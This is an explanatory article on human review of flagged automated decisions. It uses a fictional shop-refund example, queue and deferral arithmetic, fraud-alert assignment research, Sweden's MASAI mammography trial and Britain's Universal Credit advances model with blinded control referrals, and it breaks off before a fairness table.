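# Human review of flagged AI decisions: how cases reach reviewers, what reviewers see, and how long records are kept

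## How a flagged case reaches a human reviewer

In human review of flagged AI decisions, software decides most of an organisation's cases and people check some of them. Banks use it for suspicious payments, welfare departments for possible overpayments, and chatbot companies for conversations that may break their rules. The software flags any case that may need a person's attention, and the case then waits in a review queue for a human decision.

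A fictional example, with invented figures throughout, shows the steps. A customer of an online shop buys a coat for £120 and posts it back on day 27 of a 30-day return period. The parcel is delayed at a depot, and the warehouse scans it on day 33. The shop's software uses the scan date and refuses the refund as late. Under the shop's terms, the return date is the day of posting, so the refusal is wrong.

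### What raises the flag

One possible trigger is low confidence. Many models produce a probability with each answer, and a shop could send a person every decision that scores below, say, 70%. Handing a decision to a person instead of letting the software make it is called deferral. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on language models that share work with human experts, treats the burden of deferring one more case as dependent on how busy the experts already are, because their time is limited.

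A confidence test would not flag the coat case. Day 33 is plainly later than day 30, so the model scores its refusal at 98%. A separate rule catches the error by comparing the carrier's collection date with the warehouse scan and flagging every refusal where the two dates fall on opposite sides of the deadline. A rule finds only the kind of mistake its author had in mind. A second model could also check the refusals and might find other kinds, though it may miss some of the same mistakes as the first model.

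Without the rule, the case would reach a reviewer only if the customer complained. Complaints can provide evidence the shop lacks, such as a photograph of the postal receipt, but they come only from people who notice the error and have time to argue about it.

An organisation can also pick decisions for review at random. This finds few errors per hour of work, but an organisation that checks only suspicious cases learns nothing about the rest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes this problem for fraud teams, whose past decisions affect which outcomes anyone observes. The paper therefore bases the case for automating a decision on randomised audits whose results are already in. A control referral is a randomly chosen case that the organisation mixes into the queue for comparison with the flagged ones.

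### Before or after the refusal takes effect

The shop can hold the refusal until a person has reviewed it, or send it at once and review it later. Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives these two kinds of review different legal status. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer is meaningfully involved in a decision only if the review happens before the organisation applies it, while the reviewer can still change the result. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), review afterwards is called "human intervention", and the affected person has a right to request it. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. Both texts are part of the ICO's consultation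 draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which is meant to inform a statutory code. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming in November 2026.

A late review of the coat refund leaves the customer without £120 for a few weeks. Delay can do more harm when software has frozen a bank account on suspicion of fraud, one of the ICO's examples, because rent may fall due in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling software agents, treats sending cases to a person as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which anyone can still reverse the action. If no reviewer can respond in time, the design denies the action by default. This is cautious when an agent is about to delete a database, but applied to refunds it would favour the shop, because every payment that nobody reviewed in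 time would count as refused.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose the software makes 100,000 refund decisions a day and 1% of them, 1,000, are wrong. Flags catch 800 of these errors, so the sensitivity, the share of problematic cases that get a flag, is 80%. Flags also land on 5% of the 99,000 right decisions, which adds 4,950 false alarms. In total, 5,750 cases enter the queue each day, and the precision, the share of flagged cases that are problematic, is 800 divided by 5,750, or 14%. Precision is low because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces about six times as many false alarms as caught errors.

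The shop can calculate the precision of its flags from the reviewers' verdicts, if those verdicts are sound. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the 200 missed errors are among 94,250 unflagged decisions, and a random sample of 500 of those decisions would contain about one missed error.

Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can handle in a given time. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and works seven hours a day can review 84 cases a day, so the shop needs 69 reviewers to keep up with 5,750 flags a day. That leaves room for only 46 extra cases, so the team falls behind if one reviewer is absent.

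With 50 reviewers, the shop can complete 4,200 cases a day, and its backlog grows by 1,550 a day, reaching 31,000 after 20 working days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, calculates tomorrow's backlog as today's backlog plus new arrivals minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. Little's law, from queueing theory, gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per day, which here is more than seven working days. A manager can cap each person's load to keep the reviews careful, but, as *Flow-by-Flow* notes, this does not limit the backlog. The shop then has to hire, slow the software down or flag fewer cases. It can also change its routing, the rule that decides which cases go to a person, to which person, and in what order.

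Waits lengthen well before the team runs out of capacity. In the queueing model from *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), the average wait contains the factor ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The factor is 9 when the team is 90% busy and 99 when it is 99% busy. Once ρ reaches 1, waits grow without limit.

A shortage similar to the shop's occurred in Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. The welfare department can use earnings data from the tax authority to identify carers who may earn too much to qualify. The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) found that the department investigated 47% of the available alerts in 2022-23. It detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 (25%) of the 50,000 alerts it investigated. About 56,000 alerts were therefore not investigated. According to the National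 Audit Office, the department said it would have to redeploy staff from other work to check more.

The rate across all alerts is probably lower than 25%, because the department did not choose its half at random. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) reports that the department's algorithm selected the alerts that looked most "fruitful". Meanwhile, the debts of many carers kept growing. The delay could affect whether a carer was referred to prosecutors. A recoverable overpayment of £5,000 is one of the criteria on which the department normally refers a suspected fraud, and a carer on £83.30 a week reaches that sum in less than 15 months. Sayce told a UK parliamentary committee that it was "extraordinary" that anyone had thought it acceptable to look at only half the alerts.

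### What the reviewer sees

When the coat's case comes up, the reviewer opens the reviewer-facing record, a version of the case file that the shop has prepared for review. It holds the order, the two dates, the software's reason for refusing and any message from the customer. The shop may have withheld the software's score or the fact that software picked the case. Withholding such information is called blinding.

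It may also have redacted details such as the customer's name, address and card number. Reviewers often work for an outside contractor and don't need to know where the customer lives. Redaction can also help prevent bias, since a name or postcode can hint at ethnicity or income. But it can hide evidence the reviewer needs. The postal receipt that proves posting on day 27 also carries the customer's address. If the shop masks the whole receipt, the reviewer is left with a scan dated day 33 and will confirm the refusal in good faith. The ICO draft asks organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. An earlier ICO post, which Data Protection Report (2019) summarised, said reviewers should also have information that the system did not consider, or they will tend to rely on its output. Masking too much can also hide unfairness, since nobody can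 check whether the software treats two groups differently if the record no longer shows who belongs to which.

### The verdict

About 12 of the 84 cases in a reviewer's day are real errors. Confirming the software's decision is right in the other 72, so reviewers can easily form a habit of confirming. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept what the software suggests, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes its two forms in clinical work. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the reviewer confirms the refusal even though the postal receipt is on the screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to act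 because the software didn't prompt them.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 20% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% otherwise. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The product was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a tool they know.

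Other studies found less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had tested paid online workers on questions in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own jobs, but the radiologists were also specialists, so expertise alone does not prevent it. Habit may also matter, since Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors.

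The design of the review screen affects whether reviewers override the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditors and technical staff, gives organisations the standard advice to log each override with the reasons. But if confirming takes one click and overriding takes a written paragraph, this logging discourages overrides. Requiring a reason for both would remove the imbalance but slow reviews.

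An unbiased reviewer can also check too little. Bartolucci and Vivo show that in a crowded queue, every minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it, so a rational reviewer examines only cases above a risk threshold, which rises with congestion. In one of their worked examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33% when risky drafts become more common, so the reviewer skips some drafts they would have examined before.

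*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that managers test for all this by planting cases with known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the shop does this and its reviewers catch 70% of the planted cases.

### From verdict to refund

The reviewer in the coat case reads the receipt and overturns the refusal, but the customer gets no money until a person or another piece of software makes the payment. The action that follows a review is called the downstream action. It could be a corrected payment, a closed account or a report to the police. Some verdicts are never carried out, because cards expire and instructions get lost between systems. Suppose the shop carries out 90% of its reviewers' verdicts. Starting from the day's 1,000 wrong decisions, the count then falls as follows.

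| Step | Share that passes | Wrong decisions left in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags the case | 80% | 800 |
| A person reviews it in time | 73% | 584 |
| The reviewer recognises the error | 70% | 409 |
| The shop carries out the verdict | 90% | 368 |

The shop corrects about 37% of its errors, even though each step has a success rate of at least 70%. Hiring the 19 missing reviewers would raise the share of errors corrected to only about 50%.

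The 73% is 4,200 reviews divided by 5,750 flags. Multiplying it into the chain assumes that reviewers take cases without regard to their content, so that a wrong decision is as likely to be reviewed as a right one. A shop that could put the most likely errors first might fit all 800 into the day's 4,200 reviews and reach 50% without adding staff. The 73% also assumes that the shop closes cases it cannot reach. If it instead keeps them all, works in order of arrival and can reverse a refusal for only 14 working days, then after about 38 working days every newly flagged case will be reviewed too late. The steps are also not independent if Bartolucci and Vivo are right that crowding makes reviewers check less, because a longer queue would then lower both the 70% and the 73%.

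### The log and its deletion

The shop stores the inputs, the software's output, the flag, the reviewer's name and the outcome in a decision log. It deletes each entry after a fixed retention period, which is 90 days in this example.

Whether 90 days is too short or too long depends on whose interests are considered. After 90 days, the evidence is gone for a customer who contests a refusal, an auditor who wants to know whether refusals fall more heavily on one group, or a manager who discovers that one reviewer confirmed everything and wants to reopen those cases. The ICO tells organisations to prepare for reopening cases in this way, and some laws set a minimum storage period for similar reasons. But stored files can be stolen or used for another purpose, and an old suspicion can count against a customer long after it should have lapsed. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that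 hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, SecurityWeek reported. A contractor had used the images to review appeals about age, and they were still stored when the hackers got in. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord limited storage to seven days in a later test of identity checks, which leaves much less to steal but gives users only a week to dispute the result.

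The shop deletes the coat's entry on day 90 unless the customer has gone to court by then. If the customer has, the shop must keep the entry longer because of the proceedings, a duty known as a legal hold.

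## Choosing which cases people read: fraud alerts and mammograms

If the online shop starts by sending reviewers the cases the software most likely got wrong, it ignores the reviewers' own mistakes. A blurred receipt or an ambiguous clause in the terms can be as hard for a person to judge as for the software, so reviewing such cases may correct very little. Reviewers are more useful when the shop sends them the cases they judge much better than the software does.

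### The deferral rule

Suppose that a wrong decision on a case costs c pounds. The software would get the case wrong with probability s, and a reviewer would get it wrong with probability h. The expected loss, which is the average loss over many similar cases, is c × s if the software decides and c × h if the reviewer does. The review also costs r pounds in working time. Deferral pays when the software's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of review:

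c × s > c × h + r

Subtracting the reviewer's loss from both sides gives c × (s − h) > r, so whether to review a case depends on the gap between the two error rates and on the cost of an error. In three example cases, a wrong decision costs £100 and a review costs £3.

| Case | Software's error chance | Reviewer's error chance | Gap | Expected saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10 points | £10 |
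| B | 20% | 5% | 15 points | £15 |
| C | 10% | 8% | 2 points | £2 |

If the reviewer has time for all three cases, the shop should send A and B but leave C to the software, because reviewing C would save £2 on average and cost £3. If the reviewer has time for only one case, B is the best choice, although routing by low confidence would pick A, where the software is most likely to be wrong. Over 1,000 sets of three such cases, the software alone would make about 700 errors. Reviewing every A would reduce that to 600, and reviewing every B would reduce it to 550.

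The amount at stake can change the order again. If case C concerned a £1,500 watch and a wrong decision cost that full amount, the 2-point gap would be worth £30, and C would come first.

In rejection learning, software decides whether to pass a case to a person based only on its own confidence. Alves, Leitão and colleagues trace this method to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 in their paper *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). In 2018, David Madras and colleagues objected that the method ignores how well the person does the task. They proposed learning to defer, in which the system also uses a person's past decisions to learn when that person is likely to be right.

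Those past decisions are expensive to collect because many training methods need every expert's answer on every training case. But in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the usual expert queries.

### A price for the reviewer's time

When reviewers can't read every case that passes the test, the shop can add a price λ to each review and defer only when c × (s − h) > r + λ. In the example, any λ between £7 and £12 sends B to a reviewer but not A. With one more review slot, the shop would also read case A, saving £10 and spending £3, for a gain of £7. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price, so the shadow price of a review slot here is £7. It is zero when reviewers have time to spare.

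Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved how best to assign cases when each person or program must take a fixed share over the long run. For each case, the system estimates how likely each of them is to be right, subtracts an amount set for that person or program, and assigns the case to whichever has the highest result. With one reviewer and one program, this means ranking all cases by how much more likely the reviewer is than the program to be right, and giving the reviewer the top of the list. Because the shares are fixed, a reviewer with a 30% share receives 30% of the cases even if the program would do better on some of them.

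Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running tally. For a reviewer whose share of cases is 10%, the tally rises by 0.9 with each case the reviewer receives and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes elsewhere, but never below zero. The system subtracts half the tally from the reviewer's estimated accuracy. One case therefore adds a penalty of 45 percentage points, which shrinks to zero over the next nine cases unless the reviewer's advantage on one of them is large enough to outweigh it.

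The researchers tried this on medical images from the Camelyon17 collection, using two simple classifiers trained on data from different hospitals and tested on images from a third. When each classifier took half of the 2,000 images, the error rate was about 23%, lower than with random assignment. An optimistic benchmark, which had learned each classifier's strengths from the test images and had no workload limits, had an error rate of 16%. The method also beat random assignment when a human annotator and an image-recognition program shared a set of noisy photographs. In all these tests, the system received the correct answer immediately after each decision, which seldom happens in a real review queue.

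A fixed long-run share doesn't account for the current backlog, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models directly. Its penalty for one more review includes the expert's time and the expected extra delay to later cases, so it rises as the backlog grows. In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. In every round, one question arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of completing a review.

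If the experts could answer instantly, the software would do best to send them any question it had less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. With the slower experts, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 69%, even when the queue is empty. The limit falls further as questions pile up. Once eight are waiting, the queue is full and the software has to answer every new question itself.

This model assumes that the experts are always right, so expert review always helps most on the case where the software is most likely to be wrong, and the difference between cases A and B disappears. The system still has to estimate how likely the software is to be wrong, and the experiments show that a confidence score can be a very poor guide. A language model answered each question 20 times, and the score was the share of answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed,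 the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller model 68%. A routing rule that treated the score as the probability that the answer was right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. The same rule performed well on two sets of mathematics problems, where the score was more informative.

Learning the true error rates is difficult because the system gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question. If a few early reviews of one type of question happen to go well, the system may stop deferring that type, leaving an overestimate of the software's accuracy uncorrected. The proposed algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of that accuracy until there have been enough reviews. This uses scarce expert time to gather information, which is reasonable early on but harder to justify when the queue is already long.

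### Fraud alerts and simulated analysts

A bank has several analysts with different strengths, and each can read only so many alerts a day. Sending every alert to the person most likely to judge it correctly could give the best analyst more alerts than they can read. Filling that analyst's day first and passing the overflow to the next best can also cause avoidable errors. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more alert. Ana has a 5% chance of misjudging the first alert, and Ben has an 8% chance. On the second, Ana's chance is 10% and Ben's is 30%. If Ana gets the first alert because she is slightly better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of errors is 0.35. Swapping the alerts reduces it to 0.18.

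Alves and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore assign a whole batch of alerts at once. Their system, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent and another to estimate each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A standard optimisation program then searches for the best assignment within every analyst's limit. The bank can change these limits between batches without retraining either model, for example when an analyst takes a day off. To train the second model, a bank needs only one analyst's verdict on each past alert, which is often all it has.

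The test used nine simulated analysts and no human ones. They decided whether to accept or reject bank-account applications that an alert model had flagged as suspicious. The applications came from a public set of one million artificial ones, which its creators had generated from anonymised real applications, and 1.1% of the set was fraudulent. The researchers produced each analyst's verdict by taking the correct answer and flipping it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. In the main setting, about 11% of the alerts were real frauds, and the simulated analysts misjudged about 27% of the alerts, nearly always by rejecting an honest applicant.

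The researchers varied how readily the alert model flagged honest applications and how costly a missed fraud was compared with a wrongful rejection. They ran 25 variations of each of the six resulting scenarios. The nine analysts and the software each handled about a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The "older method" is a learning-to-defer system that gives each alert to the best analyst who still has capacity.

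| Honest applications flagged | Wrongful rejections that cost as much as one missed fraud | Software alone | Random assignment | Older method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

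Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. The figures in the table work out to a reduction of about 13% compared with random assignment alone. In the top-row scenario, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of the 25 variations, so the result is inconclusive. In both scenarios with a ratio of 88, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at predicting which of their verdicts would be correct. DeCCaF still won clearly in one of them, and Alves and colleagues point out that a system can also gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the software.

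These results show that the method can find patterns in analysts' mistakes if the patterns depend on details in the file, but the researchers created those patterns themselves. Real analysts may differ less from one another, or in ways that the application form doesn't show, and then the method would help less.

Alves and colleagues also warn that a system that identifies the best analyst may assign that person the hardest alerts, which will lower their measured accuracy. An employer who compares accuracy scores could then penalise its most skilled employee. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new data for retraining. These alerts would resemble control referrals, except that they come from the flagged cases and so provide no information about the unflagged ones.

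### Tired reviewers and lopsided queues

A simulated analyst's accuracy stays the same all day, but a human reviewer's can change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Under the deferral rule, h rises as a reviewer tires during the shift, so fewer cases are worth sending.

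Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that considers how far into the session the reviewer is and whether their recent verdicts were right. They tested it on everyday photographs, with simulated reviewers that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The combined accuracy of software and reviewer was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain was too uncertain to count.

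For chest X-rays, the researchers simulated a radiologist who tires over each working day. They measured how often the system gave a randomly chosen image with a given finding, such as a fracture, a higher score than an image without it. That figure rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to tell the methods apart, so the gain in a hospital would likely be smaller.

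Most of the benefit came from accounting for the time of day. In the photograph test, when the reviewer followed the usual pattern, results were at most 0.36 points worse without any information about the reviewer's recent verdicts. An organisation could therefore get much of the gain by sending fewer borderline cases late in a shift, without tracking each reviewer's performance. Tracking helped more when a reviewer had an unusually bad spell. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to monitor staff. They also note that the software takes over more decisions as the reviewer tires, which weakens oversight if the software is wrong. None of the tests involved working clinicians or content moderators.

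The mix of cases in the queue can also affect the reviewer. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays from a collection where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital might welcome that because it most wants a doctor to see those patients, but it also changes the mix of cases the doctor sees in a day. Most research on deferral assumes that this change doesn't affect the doctor's accuracy.

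To test the assumption, the researchers recruited people online and asked them to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They kept 226 participants for the analysis. Some saw an even mix, some saw 90% smooth galaxies, and some saw 10%. The smooth images came from the same pool in every group. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, 62% when 90% of the images were smooth, and 79% when 10% were.

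This is the reverse of a well-known finding from airport security and cancer screening, where people tend to miss things that rarely appear. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do when five answers in a row are "B". In an exploratory analysis of the lopsided queues, participants who switched their answer after a long run were more often wrong. The participants were amateurs who received no feedback and no warning about the mix, so the effect may be weaker in professionals who know what their queue usually contains.

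The finding matters for queues like the shop's, where about six of every seven flagged refusals are right. Some reviewers will confirm out of habit, and others may overturn a correct refusal because they have confirmed too many in a row. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, which takes almost no effort.

### The Swedish mammogram trial

Breast screening offers much stronger evidence, because researchers have tested a routing rule with real patients and radiologists. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, a breast X-ray. The second reading finds few additional cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries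 are short of breast radiologists, so it makes sense to ask which images most need a second reading.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. In earlier studies of the same software version, the highest-scoring tenth of examinations contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening.

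At least one radiologist read every examination, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. Its score determined which examinations got a second reading. The score estimates the risk of cancer and doesn't account for the radiologists' error rates. It is still a sensible guide to where a second reader can help, because a second reader can find a missed cancer only in a woman who has cancer.

The radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score for every examination, both in their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the program could mark suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after reading the image without the marks. The 1% of examinations with the highest risk, those scoring above about 9.8, had a special label, and the radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. As is usual in the region, the second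 radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could do the single readings. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

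| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
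| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with nearly the same number of false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the difference in cancers found was not statistically significant at the interim safety check, after about 80,000 women, and that the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

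The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers had decided beforehand that the AI-supported method would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

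The higher sensitivity may partly come from finding harmless cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group, but the rates in the table correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93). Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that would have been found at a later screening, and finding those early can be valuable. But some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them exposes women to treatment they don't need.

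Hernström and colleagues' findings are somewhat encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade. Later screening rounds should show how many women avoided a more advanced cancer because theirs was found early.

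The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from the other changes. The radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores and marks, and they had the instruction about the top 1%. Any of these could explain why more cancers were found. But the saving in readings comes directly from the routing, since about nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. That design keeps the radiologists' judgement independent of the score, but it adds a third reader and doesn't save any readings.

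A hospital that copies the MASAI rule of two readers for a score of 10 also has to watch for software updates, because each one can slightly change which examinations get that score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on past examinations. The older version, 1.7, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Under the MASAI rule, this update would send more cancers to two radiologists.

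### When nobody learns the right answer

The fraud experiments used simulated queues and assumed that an analyst's chance of error on a given alert was the same whatever else was in the queue. MASAI measured how reviewers performed in practice. Its 16 radiologists did their normal work with the score on the screen, knowing that for most women nobody would check their reading. If this arrangement had made them careless, the results would have reflected the harm.

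The researchers could also count missed cancers. They confirmed cancers in recalled women from tissue samples and a regional cancer registry, and the follow-up included women whom the radiologists had cleared. A cancer that the software scored as low-risk and the single reader overlooked would usually count against the AI group if it caused symptoms within two years. The figures leave out missed cancers that caused no symptoms in that time.

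Few other review queues have anything like this. A customer who gives up after a wrong refusal leaves no trace in the shop's records. A bank that rejects a new customer as a likely fraudster never finds out how that customer would have used the account. Unlike tumours, fraudsters also change their methods once they learn which applications get through. In these settings, the organisation usually treats the reviewer's verdict as correct, which makes its estimates of both error rates unreliable.

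Suppose the shop's software makes 1,000 decisions of one type and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers read all 1,000 and overturn 50 of the wrong decisions, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 50 of the original errors and adds 90 new ones, so 140 decisions are now wrong instead of 100. The decision log counts all 140 overturned decisions as corrections, which makes human review look badly needed for this type of case. A system that learns from this log will send even more of these cases to people.

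Random checks reveal the problem only if they use evidence that doesn't depend on the first reviewer's opinion, such as proof of the posting date from the carrier or the customer. Such evidence exists for Carer's Allowance, because a payslip can usually show what a carer earned. The welfare department could have checked a random sample of the alerts it didn't review and estimated how many overpayments they contained.

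## Hiding the risk score from reviewers: welfare payments in Britain and the Netherlands

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Carer's Allowance, does check random cases in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. In the meantime they can ask for an advance, a loan of up to that payment's estimated amount. In 2024-25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

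These loans attracted fraud once people could apply for them online. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a National Audit Office figure of 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in about 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. For a time the department made every applicant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid. It now uses a machine learning model, the Universal Credit Advances model, to help choose which requests its staff check.

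### How a request reaches a member of staff

The Department for Work and Pensions describes how it screens requests for Universal Credit advances in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a government register of algorithms. The model was trained on the outcomes of past requests. When a new request comes in, the Universal Credit computer system sends the claim's details to the model, which calculates the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go straight to an employee before any money is paid.

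The employee also receives control referrals, which include requests picked at random from those that the model rated as low-risk. The two kinds arrive mixed together, and the employee isn't shown the risk rating or told that a model made the referral. They review the available information on each request and approve or decline it. A person whose request is declined can appeal or ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

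This blinding is incomplete. The department automatically approves requests that no fraud check has picked out, so staff can infer that each request they see was selected for some reason. They can't tell why, because other fraud checks also refer requests and any referral might be a control. The protection depends on the share of referrals that are controls. If only one referral in 50 were a control, an employee who assumed that every request had raised suspicion would nearly always be right. The department does not disclose how widely it uses the model, citing a freedom-of-information exemption for crime prevention.

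### What the control referrals measure

The controls also show whether the model finds more fraud than random selection would. DWP's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random sample.

The department confusingly describes that sample as combining random low-risk requests with random high-risk ones "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio could never exceed 2. For example, if staff refused 20% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, they would refuse 10% of the mixed sample, so the high-risk rate would be exactly twice as high. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would make the ratio smaller. The department presumably takes the same fraction of each group, such as 1%, so that the sample resembles the full set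 of requests, or it adjusts the results to the same effect.

Hiding the scores from staff makes the ratio of 2.9 more credible. If staff miss half of the fraud in both groups, the ratio stays the same. But staff who knew the scores might search high-risk files more thoroughly, or give those claimants less benefit of the doubt. They would then refuse more of those claimants, and the model would appear better than it is.

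The ratio doesn't show how often a flag is right. It would be 2.9 whether staff refused 29% of flagged requests and 10% of random ones, or 2.9% and 1%. The department didn't publish the refusal rate for either group.

### Which claimants the model flags

The assessment uses two measures to compare groups of claimants. "Risking disparity" is the share of a group's requests that the model rates as high-risk, divided by the same share in a comparison group. "Outcome disparity" is the share of a group's high-risk requests that staff refuse, divided by the same share in the comparison group. The department calls a difference notable if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

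The last column of the table multiplies the two measures. It gives each group's relative chance of being both flagged and refused.

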